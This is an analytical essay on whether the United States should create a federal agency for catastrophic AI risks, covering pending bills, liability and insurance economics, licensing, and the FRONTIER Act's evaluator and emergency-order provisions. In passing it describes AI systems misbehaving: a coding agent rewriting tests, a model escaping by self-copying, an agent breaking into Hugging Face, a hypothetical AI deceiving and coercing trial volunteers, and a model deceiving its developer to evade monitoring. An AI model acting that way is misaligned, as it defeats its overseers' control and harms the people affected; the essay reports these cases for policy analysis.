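# Should the United States create a federal agency for catastrophic AI risks?

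## The question and the terms it uses

The United States has no federal agency whose job is to prevent mass harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and policymakers have argued since 2023 over whether to create one. Supporters want a body with the staff and legal power to examine the most capable AI systems and block the release of any that looks too dangerous. Opponents think that existing regulators, criminal law and the courts already address most of the risks, or that a new regulator would slow American companies down for little gain in safety. By early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had counted three serious bills on the most advanced AI, each of which would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on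 preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Much of AI policy is outside this dispute. Congress is also debating children's use of chatbots, copyright, jobs and the electricity that data centers use, and it could settle all of those issues without addressing the risk of mass harm.

### Models and risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a statute that uses the term needs a fixed test. Some drafters use the amount of computation that went into training. A threshold of 10^26 operations is common, but a bill to ban superintelligence sets it at 10^25, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Others use training cost and revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned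 their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A third approach is to measure what a model can do. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 tells officials to set the threshold with a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattack, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought in 2023 that capability would make the better test, and the law firm Pillsbury gives the ability to help create novel biological agents as one possible measure.

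It matters whether a law uses computation, capability or revenue to decide which AI models it covers. A developer can calculate the computation before training begins, but computation is only a proxy for danger, and a later, smaller model may match an earlier, much larger one. Capability is the real concern, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until somebody has tested it, so a law based on capability depends on having a competent tester. A revenue test misses internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, because a model that nobody outside has paid for has earned nothing.

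Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of mass death or very large economic damage. Bills set numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are low enough to include some bad industrial accidents as well as a pandemic that killed millions. An argument that justifies drastic powers against such a pandemic may not justify them against an industrial accident.

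Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Suppose a man with a grudge and some training in biology asks a model how to grow a pathogen, and the model corrects his mistakes until he succeeds. Uplift is how much the model increased his chance of success compared with his chance without AI. If he would have succeeded with a textbook and a search engine, the uplift was small, even if the conversation looks alarming.

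Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. For example, a company might tell a coding agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. At this scale, an engineer could notice the change and undo it.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The clearest example would be a model that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer shuts down the original. A milder case has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during an internal test in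 which OpenAI was prompting models to hack, and that the model was unreleased. OpenAI had not asked it to attack another company.

These differences also matter in law. A misuse case has a culprit, and building a biological weapon is already a federal crime. A loss of control, however, may involve no one with criminal intent, only a company that took more or less care.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, explained that OpenAI shared the parameters of its strongest models only with its partner Microsoft and sold access through its own servers, which let it watch for misuse and act on it. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer control misuse this way, and a government can no longer have the model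 recalled.

### What an agency can be, and what it can do

People in this debate use "agency" to mean different things. At one end is the independent commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Several members run it together for fixed terms, an arrangement meant to keep it at a distance from the White House. For the same reason, Congress has usually also limited by statute the president's power to dismiss such members, though the courts decide whether those limits hold.

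A bureau inside a department is less independent but can have just as much power. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and its head answers to a cabinet secretary, yet companies may not sell a new drug without its approval. Congress can also create a whole department. The bill to ban superintelligence would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence with its own secretary.

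An office under an appointed official is the quickest to set up because the president can create it without Congress. For the same reason, it gives the government no new legal powers. In October 2026, Trump announced one such office, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that its task is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI.

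The type of agency with the least legal power is a testing centre that cannot make rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. It can warn the rest of the government about a model, but it cannot order the developer to do anything. CAISI could gain that power without becoming a new agency. Hashim and colleagues write that one of the December bills would let it require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

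So the legal form settles less than the powers do. Five powers come up repeatedly.

- Rulemaking is the writing of binding rules by an agency under authority that Congress has delegated to it. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and answers them before it issues the final rule, and companies can then challenge that rule in court.
- Pre-deployment approval, also called licensing or preclearance, means that a developer may not release a model until a government body has permitted it. Without a decision there is no release, so a slow regulator holds up safe models along with dangerous ones.
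- Auditing is an outsider's check of a developer's models and safeguards against what the developer has claimed or the law demands. The auditor may be a government employee or an independent evaluator, which some bills call an "independent verification organization" and would have the government license.
- An emergency order compels a developer to suspend or restrict a model at once. One bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue such an order on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).
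- Civil penalties are fines that need no criminal conviction. Under the AI Kill Switch Act they would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would owe the whole of it after 25 days.

Any federal law could also override state laws, which is called preemption. A federal "floor" overrides only weaker state rules, while a "ceiling" also overrides stronger ones. A weak federal agency with a ceiling could therefore leave the country with less regulation than before.

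### From the 2023 hearing to the 2026 elections

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman said he would set up an agency to license AI projects once their capabilities passed a certain level, with the power to revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits, and specific safety tests before release, such as testing whether a model can replicate itself and escape from its developer's systems. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, asked for a safety review like the FDA's and for a monitoring agency that could recall a product. Senator Lindsey Graham gave the example of nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence.

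Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, and her exchange with Senator Christopher Coons covered much of the current debate. She wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI, said that existing regulators had authority in their own fields, and worried that creating an agency would delay action on present harms. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the powers they needed.

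Even then, Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not require a licensing agency, but that later ones, closer to artificial general intelligence, would. In his written testimony, he asked the government only to "consider" licensing or registration for models above a threshold of capabilities, and did not say who should run it.

No licensing agency followed. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included testing and reporting requirements for developers, and the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters read as a sign of lighter regulation. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, removing the word "safety" but keeping the voluntary testing. Altman's emphasis also changed. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025,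 he focused on innovation, and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from that of 2023.

The Trump administration has consistently preferred voluntary arrangements. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress against "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". According to Tech Policy Press, some officials then compared a scheme they were planning to an "FDA for AI". But the executive order that Trump signed in June rules out mandatory licensing and only invites developers to show the government their models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president used the occasion to praise working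 with AI companies instead of regulating them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. These arrangements may be less voluntary in practice, since Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement in one pending bill as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

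In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House against 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that question mixes two issues, and many people who dislike a data center nearby may have no view on federal licensing. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Without those votes, a new agency needs Trump's signature, and he would probably nominate its first head.

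### Three questions in one

"Should there be a federal agency for AI?" bundles together three questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

1. Does the country need binding rules against catastrophic AI risks, or will voluntary commitments do?
2. Must somebody enforce those rules before harm occurs, or is it enough to punish and compensate afterwards?
3. Must the enforcer be a new body?

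A person can consistently support binding rules without supporting advance enforcement. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers, and the courts would apply it after the fact. A person can also support advance enforcement without wanting a new body. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, which has existed since 2002. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants binding rules, advance enforcement and a new body. Her framework would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, much as national banks do, and would create an authority to grant charters to the smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

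Advocates on both sides confuse the question of whether AI needs binding rules with the question of who should enforce them. Supporters of an agency often quote the industry's warnings. AP reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Anyone who believes the chance is even a tenth as large has a strong reason to want binding rules, and probably enforcement before any harm occurs, because no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale and there might be no one left to sue. But the estimate doesn't help decide whether the enforcer should be a new commission, a stronger CAISI or Homeland Security. The White House framework goes from the second question to the first. In one sentence, it rejects a new rulemaking body and recommends existing regulators together with "industry-led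 standards". Existing regulators are an alternative to a new agency, but the standards, if they stay voluntary, are an alternative to having rules at all.

The questions also depend on different facts. The need for binding rules depends on how likely the harms are and whether companies keep their promises when doing so is expensive. The case for enforcement before harm occurs depends on whether the damage is reversible and whether those responsible could pay for it. The case for a new body depends on how it would compare with existing institutions, although the line between new and existing is blurry, since a regulator created inside the Commerce Department could be called either a new body or a reorganisation. If the government lacks legal authority, Congress can give that to CAISI by amending a statute, and if it lacks experts, Congress can pay for them at any agency. Only a lack of independence,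 from the president or from a department that also promotes American industry, clearly calls for a separate institution.

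## The case for a new agency and the case against it

The case for a new agency needs five premises.

1. Some harms from advanced AI could be catastrophic.
2. AI developers do not bear the full cost of those harms, and lawsuits after the event cannot correct this.
3. Existing agencies lack the mandate or the skill to require precautions beforehand.
4. A federal body could reach the models and the people from which the risk comes.
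5. Such a body would do more good than harm.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises should want binding rules and an enforcer who can act before harm occurs. The enforcer could be an existing agency with wider powers and a bigger budget. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, for instance, calls for safety standards, audits by certified outside groups, and serious civil and criminal penalties. The Commerce Department could administer all of these without a new institution.

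Even the fifth premise does not prove the conclusion, because it only compares a new agency with doing nothing. It is more useful to compare a new agency with an existing office, such as CAISI, that gets the same powers and money.

The first premise can hold even if a catastrophe is unlikely. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that the incidents disclosed by leading AI labs include no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. That is weak evidence about rare events, because if the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the chance of a decade without one would be 99%.

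Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, is a leading opponent of a new agency. He complains that too much of the policy debate is about science-fiction worst cases. But in *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, a draft book chapter, he accepts that governments may sometimes have to act when national security threats are "clearer and more immediate". So part of the disagreement is about how early the government should act, and that depends on whether fear of lawsuits would make companies careful enough to keep the public safe in the meantime.

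### When lawsuits are not enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that matter in deciding whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or regulation.

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. That makes sense if the company understands the risk better than the government does.
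- **Ability to pay.** A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Escape from suit.** Some companies that cause harm never face a lawsuit, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to them.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have work to do only when somebody sues, while a regulator costs money every year.

Shavell thought that societies had mostly sorted activities sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating large hazards to health and the environment.

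For frontier AI, some factors favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know far more than officials about how their models behave, which favours liability, although the government may know more about who is trying to obtain a pathogen. The chance that a developer escapes suit favours regulation, because after a biological attack investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. Administrative cost matters little when only a handful of companies train frontier models. The remaining factor, ability to pay, matters most for the largest harms.

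Shavell put this into a formula in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when the company minimises

x + p(x) × h.

Now let y be the company's assets and q the probability that the victims sue. A company that cares only about its own money minimises

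x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by 0.05% of $1 trillion, or $500 million a year, which is more than it costs. But the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million a year. That is far less than the precaution costs, so the firm skips it. This assumes that victims always sue and win. If they did so only half the time, the firm would save $25 million a year.

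The result depends on the firm's size. With the same probabilities, a firm worth $400 billion would break even on the precaution, and one worth $1 trillion would have exactly the incentive society wants it to have. However, much of an AI company's market value consists of future profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe out most of those before any court reached a verdict.

Real executives also care about their reputations and staying alive, so they may take precautions that the formula would not predict. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists pressures that push them to take more risk, namely the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the hope of a government bailout.

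Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model, because the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do and so sets one standard to suit the average. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and riskier ones too little. Regulation still beats liability if companies could pay for only a small part of the harm, if victims are unlikely to sue, or if the companies are similar. The best policy is usually to use both. The prospect of paying damages pushes riskier companies beyond the legal minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it would under regulation alone. But if companies could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, adding liability to a good standard brings no benefit.

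Shavell's model gives decent support to the second premise, at least for harms much larger than a developer's assets. It doesn't support the fifth, because it assumes that the regulator, though it lacks information, always tries to minimise the total cost to society. That leaves out the possibility that industry or politicians will capture the agency.

### Closing the gap with liability and insurance

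The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks better liability law could provide most of the protection needed against AI risk. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two failings in current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts tightly limit punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost.

Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. He argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that strict liability would also encourage safety research. Under a negligence rule, a company only has to follow established safety practices, and no practices yet make very capable AI reliably safe.

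Strict liability does not help with the worked example, though, because the $50 million figure already assumes that the firm pays whether or not it was careless. The harm is ten times what the firm is worth, so it cannot pay in full. Weil recognises this and proposes punitive damages for near misses, when a company can afford to pay them.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, doing $100,000 of harm to each. If the jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would therefore make the developer pay each victim another $20 million, even though the catastrophe never happened.

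This is clever, but it works only if a near miss comes before the catastrophe. Weil concedes that developers who think near misses are unlikely may rationally take too much risk. If there were only a one in ten chance that a system would first fail in some small, visible way, a developer deciding whether to deploy it would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference. Weil also admits that the precautions that best prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones.

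Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for them, and dislike awards that are many times the victim's loss; in Weil's example, the multiple is 200. A legislature could change those rules, but somebody would still have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study. That's a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulators would find the estimate easy. But a developer has to guess the jury's estimate before it deploys the system, and if juries differ wildly, the incentive will be poorly matched to the risk.

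Compulsory insurance would work even before a near miss. Weil would require developers to carry cover that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital instead. In the worked example, each $100 billion of cover on top of the firm's own assets would make the precaution worth another $50 million a year, if the insurer could see the precaution and cut the premium accordingly. The firm would need $300 billion of cover to break even on the precaution, and it is far from clear that anyone would sell such a policy.

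Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurers can outweigh this effect by inspecting developers, setting conditions and funding safety research, but he doesn't expect them to do so without government intervention. He wants an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. Ideally, the major developers would all be covered by one specialised insurer that they owned jointly, and the law would stop each of them from insuring itself through a subsidiary instead. That insurer would be rather like a private regulator. Trout does not compare this arrangement with licensing in any depth.

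Under either plan, a public body would still have to decide which capabilities trigger the requirement and how much coverage is enough. Weil calls compulsory insurance "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. He also accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary for open-weight models and for protecting frontier models against hacking by foreign states. Liability reform would therefore narrow the gap in the second premise, mostly for risks that give some warning, and reduce a regulator's work, but the government would still need an office that understands frontier models.

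### The case for licensing

The fourth premise is that a federal body could reach the source of the risk. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because training a frontier model takes a huge, visible data centre full of scarce chips. He considers the supply chain for these chips easier to control than the one for nuclear technology. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

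Belfield would build up to licensing in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, much as nuclear plant operators submit a written case that the plant is safe. Later, developers might need approval for the training run itself, as regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments. The regulator could approve the finished model separately, and demand more tests or stronger safeguards before doing so. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips it needed.

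Belfield argues for regulating training, before a model reaches the public, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it could be stolen. Approval at release would come too late to prevent theft or harm during internal deployment.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous models need enormous amounts of computation. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made that untrue. A US licence would also have limited control over foreign developers and models that people have already downloaded.

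Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, raises a different problem in *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*. He thinks traditional regulation will not contain the risks because even developers cannot predict or explain everything their models do. A regulator might require safeguards against an agent that empties bank accounts, but a skilled criminal could trick the model into ignoring them. This is a good reason to doubt that a licence would prove a model safe. But insurers and juries would have to judge the same opaque systems, so it is little reason to prefer them to a regulator. A regulator can also refuse to let a company release a model that nobody understands well enough.

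### The case against a new agency

Thierer thinks Congress should give existing agencies a chance, with more money or training where they need it, before it adds another bureaucracy. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2024, he counted 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 federal departments, many of them already examining AI in their fields. He points out that the country never had a "Federal Computer Commission" and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes him making the same argument against a Department of AI.

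Regulation can also cause deaths by keeping people from using something good. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier fuels. This concession is more telling because Winter and Bullock do not share Thierer's hands-off approach. If AI could cure diseases or prevent a pandemic, an agency that delayed it for years could do enormous harm without anybody noticing.

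Opponents are also right that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. In a later House hearing, Thierer cited a Massachusetts memo stating that consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. This is a strong argument against a general AI agency that would police products such as chatbots and hiring software. It is much weaker for mass harm, because criminal law relies on the threat of punishment. A terrorist who expects to die has little reason to fear prison, and if people lose control of an AI system, there may be no culprit to punish.

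The argument from sector expertise works for products that belong to a sector. An agency that knows medicine will usually judge a diagnostic tool better than an agency that knows AI, and Thierer himself gives data privacy and driverless cars as examples of where separate laws are sensible. But a frontier model can write software, answer questions about virology and run a customer service desk, and no sector regulator is responsible for its capabilities before someone puts it to a particular use.

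In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute endorses the White House's advice against creating any new rulemaking body. It also expects federal law to displace some state rules, especially those for large frontier labs. Under this approach, the companies that build the most capable models would face fewer binding rules than they do today, unless Congress gave the job of regulating them to an existing agency.

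Thierer also wants the law to judge what AI systems do rather than how companies build them. But if regulators wait to see what a system does in the world, they will act too late to prevent irreversible harm. Testing models before release partly avoids this problem, because it measures behaviour without dictating design. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whom Thierer praised for his focus on outcomes, has since moved some way towards binding rules. Brookings reports that his draft bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require outside audits of frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also preempt state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it does too little.

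The claim that early rules turn bad guesses into law is harder to answer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, which criticises proposals for a federal AI agency and for licensing, uses a phrase from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules written before anyone understands the problem: "Ready! Fire! Aim!" Winter and Bullock give the example of a law on home taping of music that Congress passed in 1992. The personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. They add that regulations tend to stay in place even after people see that they were a mistake.

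This counts most heavily against detailed technical requirements, especially those in statutes, which only Congress can change. It counts less against the power to test models and halt one that fails. It also modestly supports having an agency, since an agency can revise a compute threshold without waiting for a new law.

Critics of licensing also warn that it protects incumbents, because a large company can afford lawyers and paperwork that a start-up can't. Belfield replies that no start-up can afford a frontier training run anyway, and that compliance would cost little compared with the run. This argument holds as long as the threshold stays above what small companies can reach. If the threshold didn't rise as computing became cheaper, ordinary developers would need licences too. The argument also doesn't address a well-funded challenger that is large enough to need a licence but has no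 experience of getting one.

A licensing power could also grow out of a registration requirement. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, China started with light rules that required companies to register their algorithms with the state. Officials then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics, which turned registration into a licence. An American company could challenge such a refusal in court, but a government that controlled access to the most useful AI models would have a lot of leverage over their developers even if courts rarely decided such cases.

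Most of these objections weaken the fifth premise but not the first three, at least for catastrophic risks. How much they weaken it depends on the agency's powers. The bill to ban superintelligence is especially vulnerable to them because, as The Standard explains, it would halt advanced AI development until its new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Slow hiring would therefore prolong the halt for American developers while foreign ones kept working. An agency that could only inspect models and seek an emergency order would do far less harm if it turned out to be unnecessary.

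### Strengthening an existing body

A middle position is that frontier AI needs government oversight but an existing institution should provide it. Winter and Bullock argue that the government should avoid heavy rules for now while it builds the ability to regulate well later. Recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will start too late. They think almost any amount of public money would be worth spending on this preparation, because the main downside they worry about is lost innovation, and preparation causes very little of that.

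Winter and Bullock's position answers Thierer fairly well, because if the danger never appears, the country has wasted some tax revenue and the companies have lost almost nothing. It answers the worked example less convincingly. The $200 million precaution in that example is worth taking every year, including the years when nothing has gone wrong, and a company with no legal duty to take it will go on skipping it while the government prepares. Winter and Bullock want regulation once the need is clear, but people will disagree about when that is. Three months after they published, OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face, which some will see as the signal to regulate and others as a contained accident.

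Other versions of the middle position would impose duties immediately. Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. In the Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, proposes that outside bodies test the models while CAISI, the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts together decide how much risk is acceptable.

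Both proposals come from interested parties. Anthropic would have to obey its own bill, and Fathom is promoting a model that its people developed. But the proposals show that a person can accept all of the first four premises and still reject a new agency. That person would have to believe that the Commerce Department can hire people who understand frontier models, and that it would act against a leading American company even when the president wanted that company to win.

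## The bodies that have been proposed and the powers each would have

The leading bills in Congress would rely on the Commerce Department, but lawmakers' first proposals did not. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced models. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower scheme, limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and left open whether a new agency or an existing one should run it. Their bill of December 2024, S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It also covered advanced chips and rented computing power. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later.

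In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do classified weapons work. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until they had complied with the programme, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill keeps the block on release from the senators' earlier proposal but drops the new body. The most detailed bill of 2026 would create a new office but let companies release models without its permission.

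### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also dealt with schools, jobs and research funding.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by stopping just short of the threshold and resuming training afterwards. The Act sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it as well as its own.

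- A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or started to. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and tell the government within 72 hours when it learns of a critical safety incident.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the past three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and hire an outsider each year to check that it did. It must also report regularly, normally every three months, on the risks from its internal use of its own models.
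- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same three years. It must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough.

The spending test only partly fixes the problem with revenue thresholds, because a laboratory must also meet a revenue test to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in that tier and would not need a safety plan.

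The bill's thresholds for catastrophic risk are 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

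Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's parameters, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so companies have to decide for themselves what to report. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models.

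The office can raise the thresholds if they cover too many developers, but it cannot lower them if they cover too few. Raising the computation threshold could keep cheaper computing from eventually bringing ordinary companies into the system. The bill also requires the office to take account of advances in algorithms, but those are a reason to lower that threshold, which would take another act of Congress.

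Large developers would also have to register. They could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. As written, the bill requires only a filing. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office would have no ground for rejecting a company that fills it in truthfully. Still, the rule resembles licensing, and the James Madison Institute fears that registration will turn into it. The penalty for ignoring the rule is $10,000 a day, a negligible amount for a company of that size.

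### How the evaluators would work

The licensed evaluators would make most of the judgments. A very large developer would have to give its evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the evaluator would send its report to the company and the government at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to soften the findings. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the evaluator would have another seven to say whether it considers the plan adequate. If the evaluator decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

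Evaluators accept a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits exceeded that. A very large developer has, by definition, taken in more than $5 billion in three years, and its customers presumably valued the product at more than they paid. The developer could therefore make a decent case for a risk that most people would find alarming. Economists would defend the standard, since a fixed limit on risk might keep a cure for cancer off the market. But most of the people who bear the risk are not customers, and the bill does not specify whether that should count.

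If a report reveals an imminent danger, the Secretary can stop the model. If it reveals a serious fault but no imminent danger, the company must describe what it will do about the fault, but the bill gives no official an express power to order a repair. The office's rules are supposed to cover when corrective action is compulsory, so a determined official might use them to require repairs.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the same use of private evaluators in the June draft, arguing that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the laboratories. That is plausible, since the government struggles to match the industry's pay. However, developers choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator with a reputation for leniency might attract clients easily. The bill mainly addresses this by requiring that an evaluator lose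 its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, but this penalty comes too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed evaluators to be careful, because the bill makes them immune unless someone dies or is seriously injured and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The immunity has some justification, because evaluators are far smaller businesses than the developers they check and could never pay for a catastrophe anyway, and few firms might take the work without protection. But the immunity would leave the office that licenses evaluators almost entirely responsible for making sure they are careful.

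### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary has the power to stop a model, and must consult the new office first but does not need its agreement. An order can cover development and internal use as well as public release. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary normally warns the company and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest, and must show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order,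 which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires new findings.

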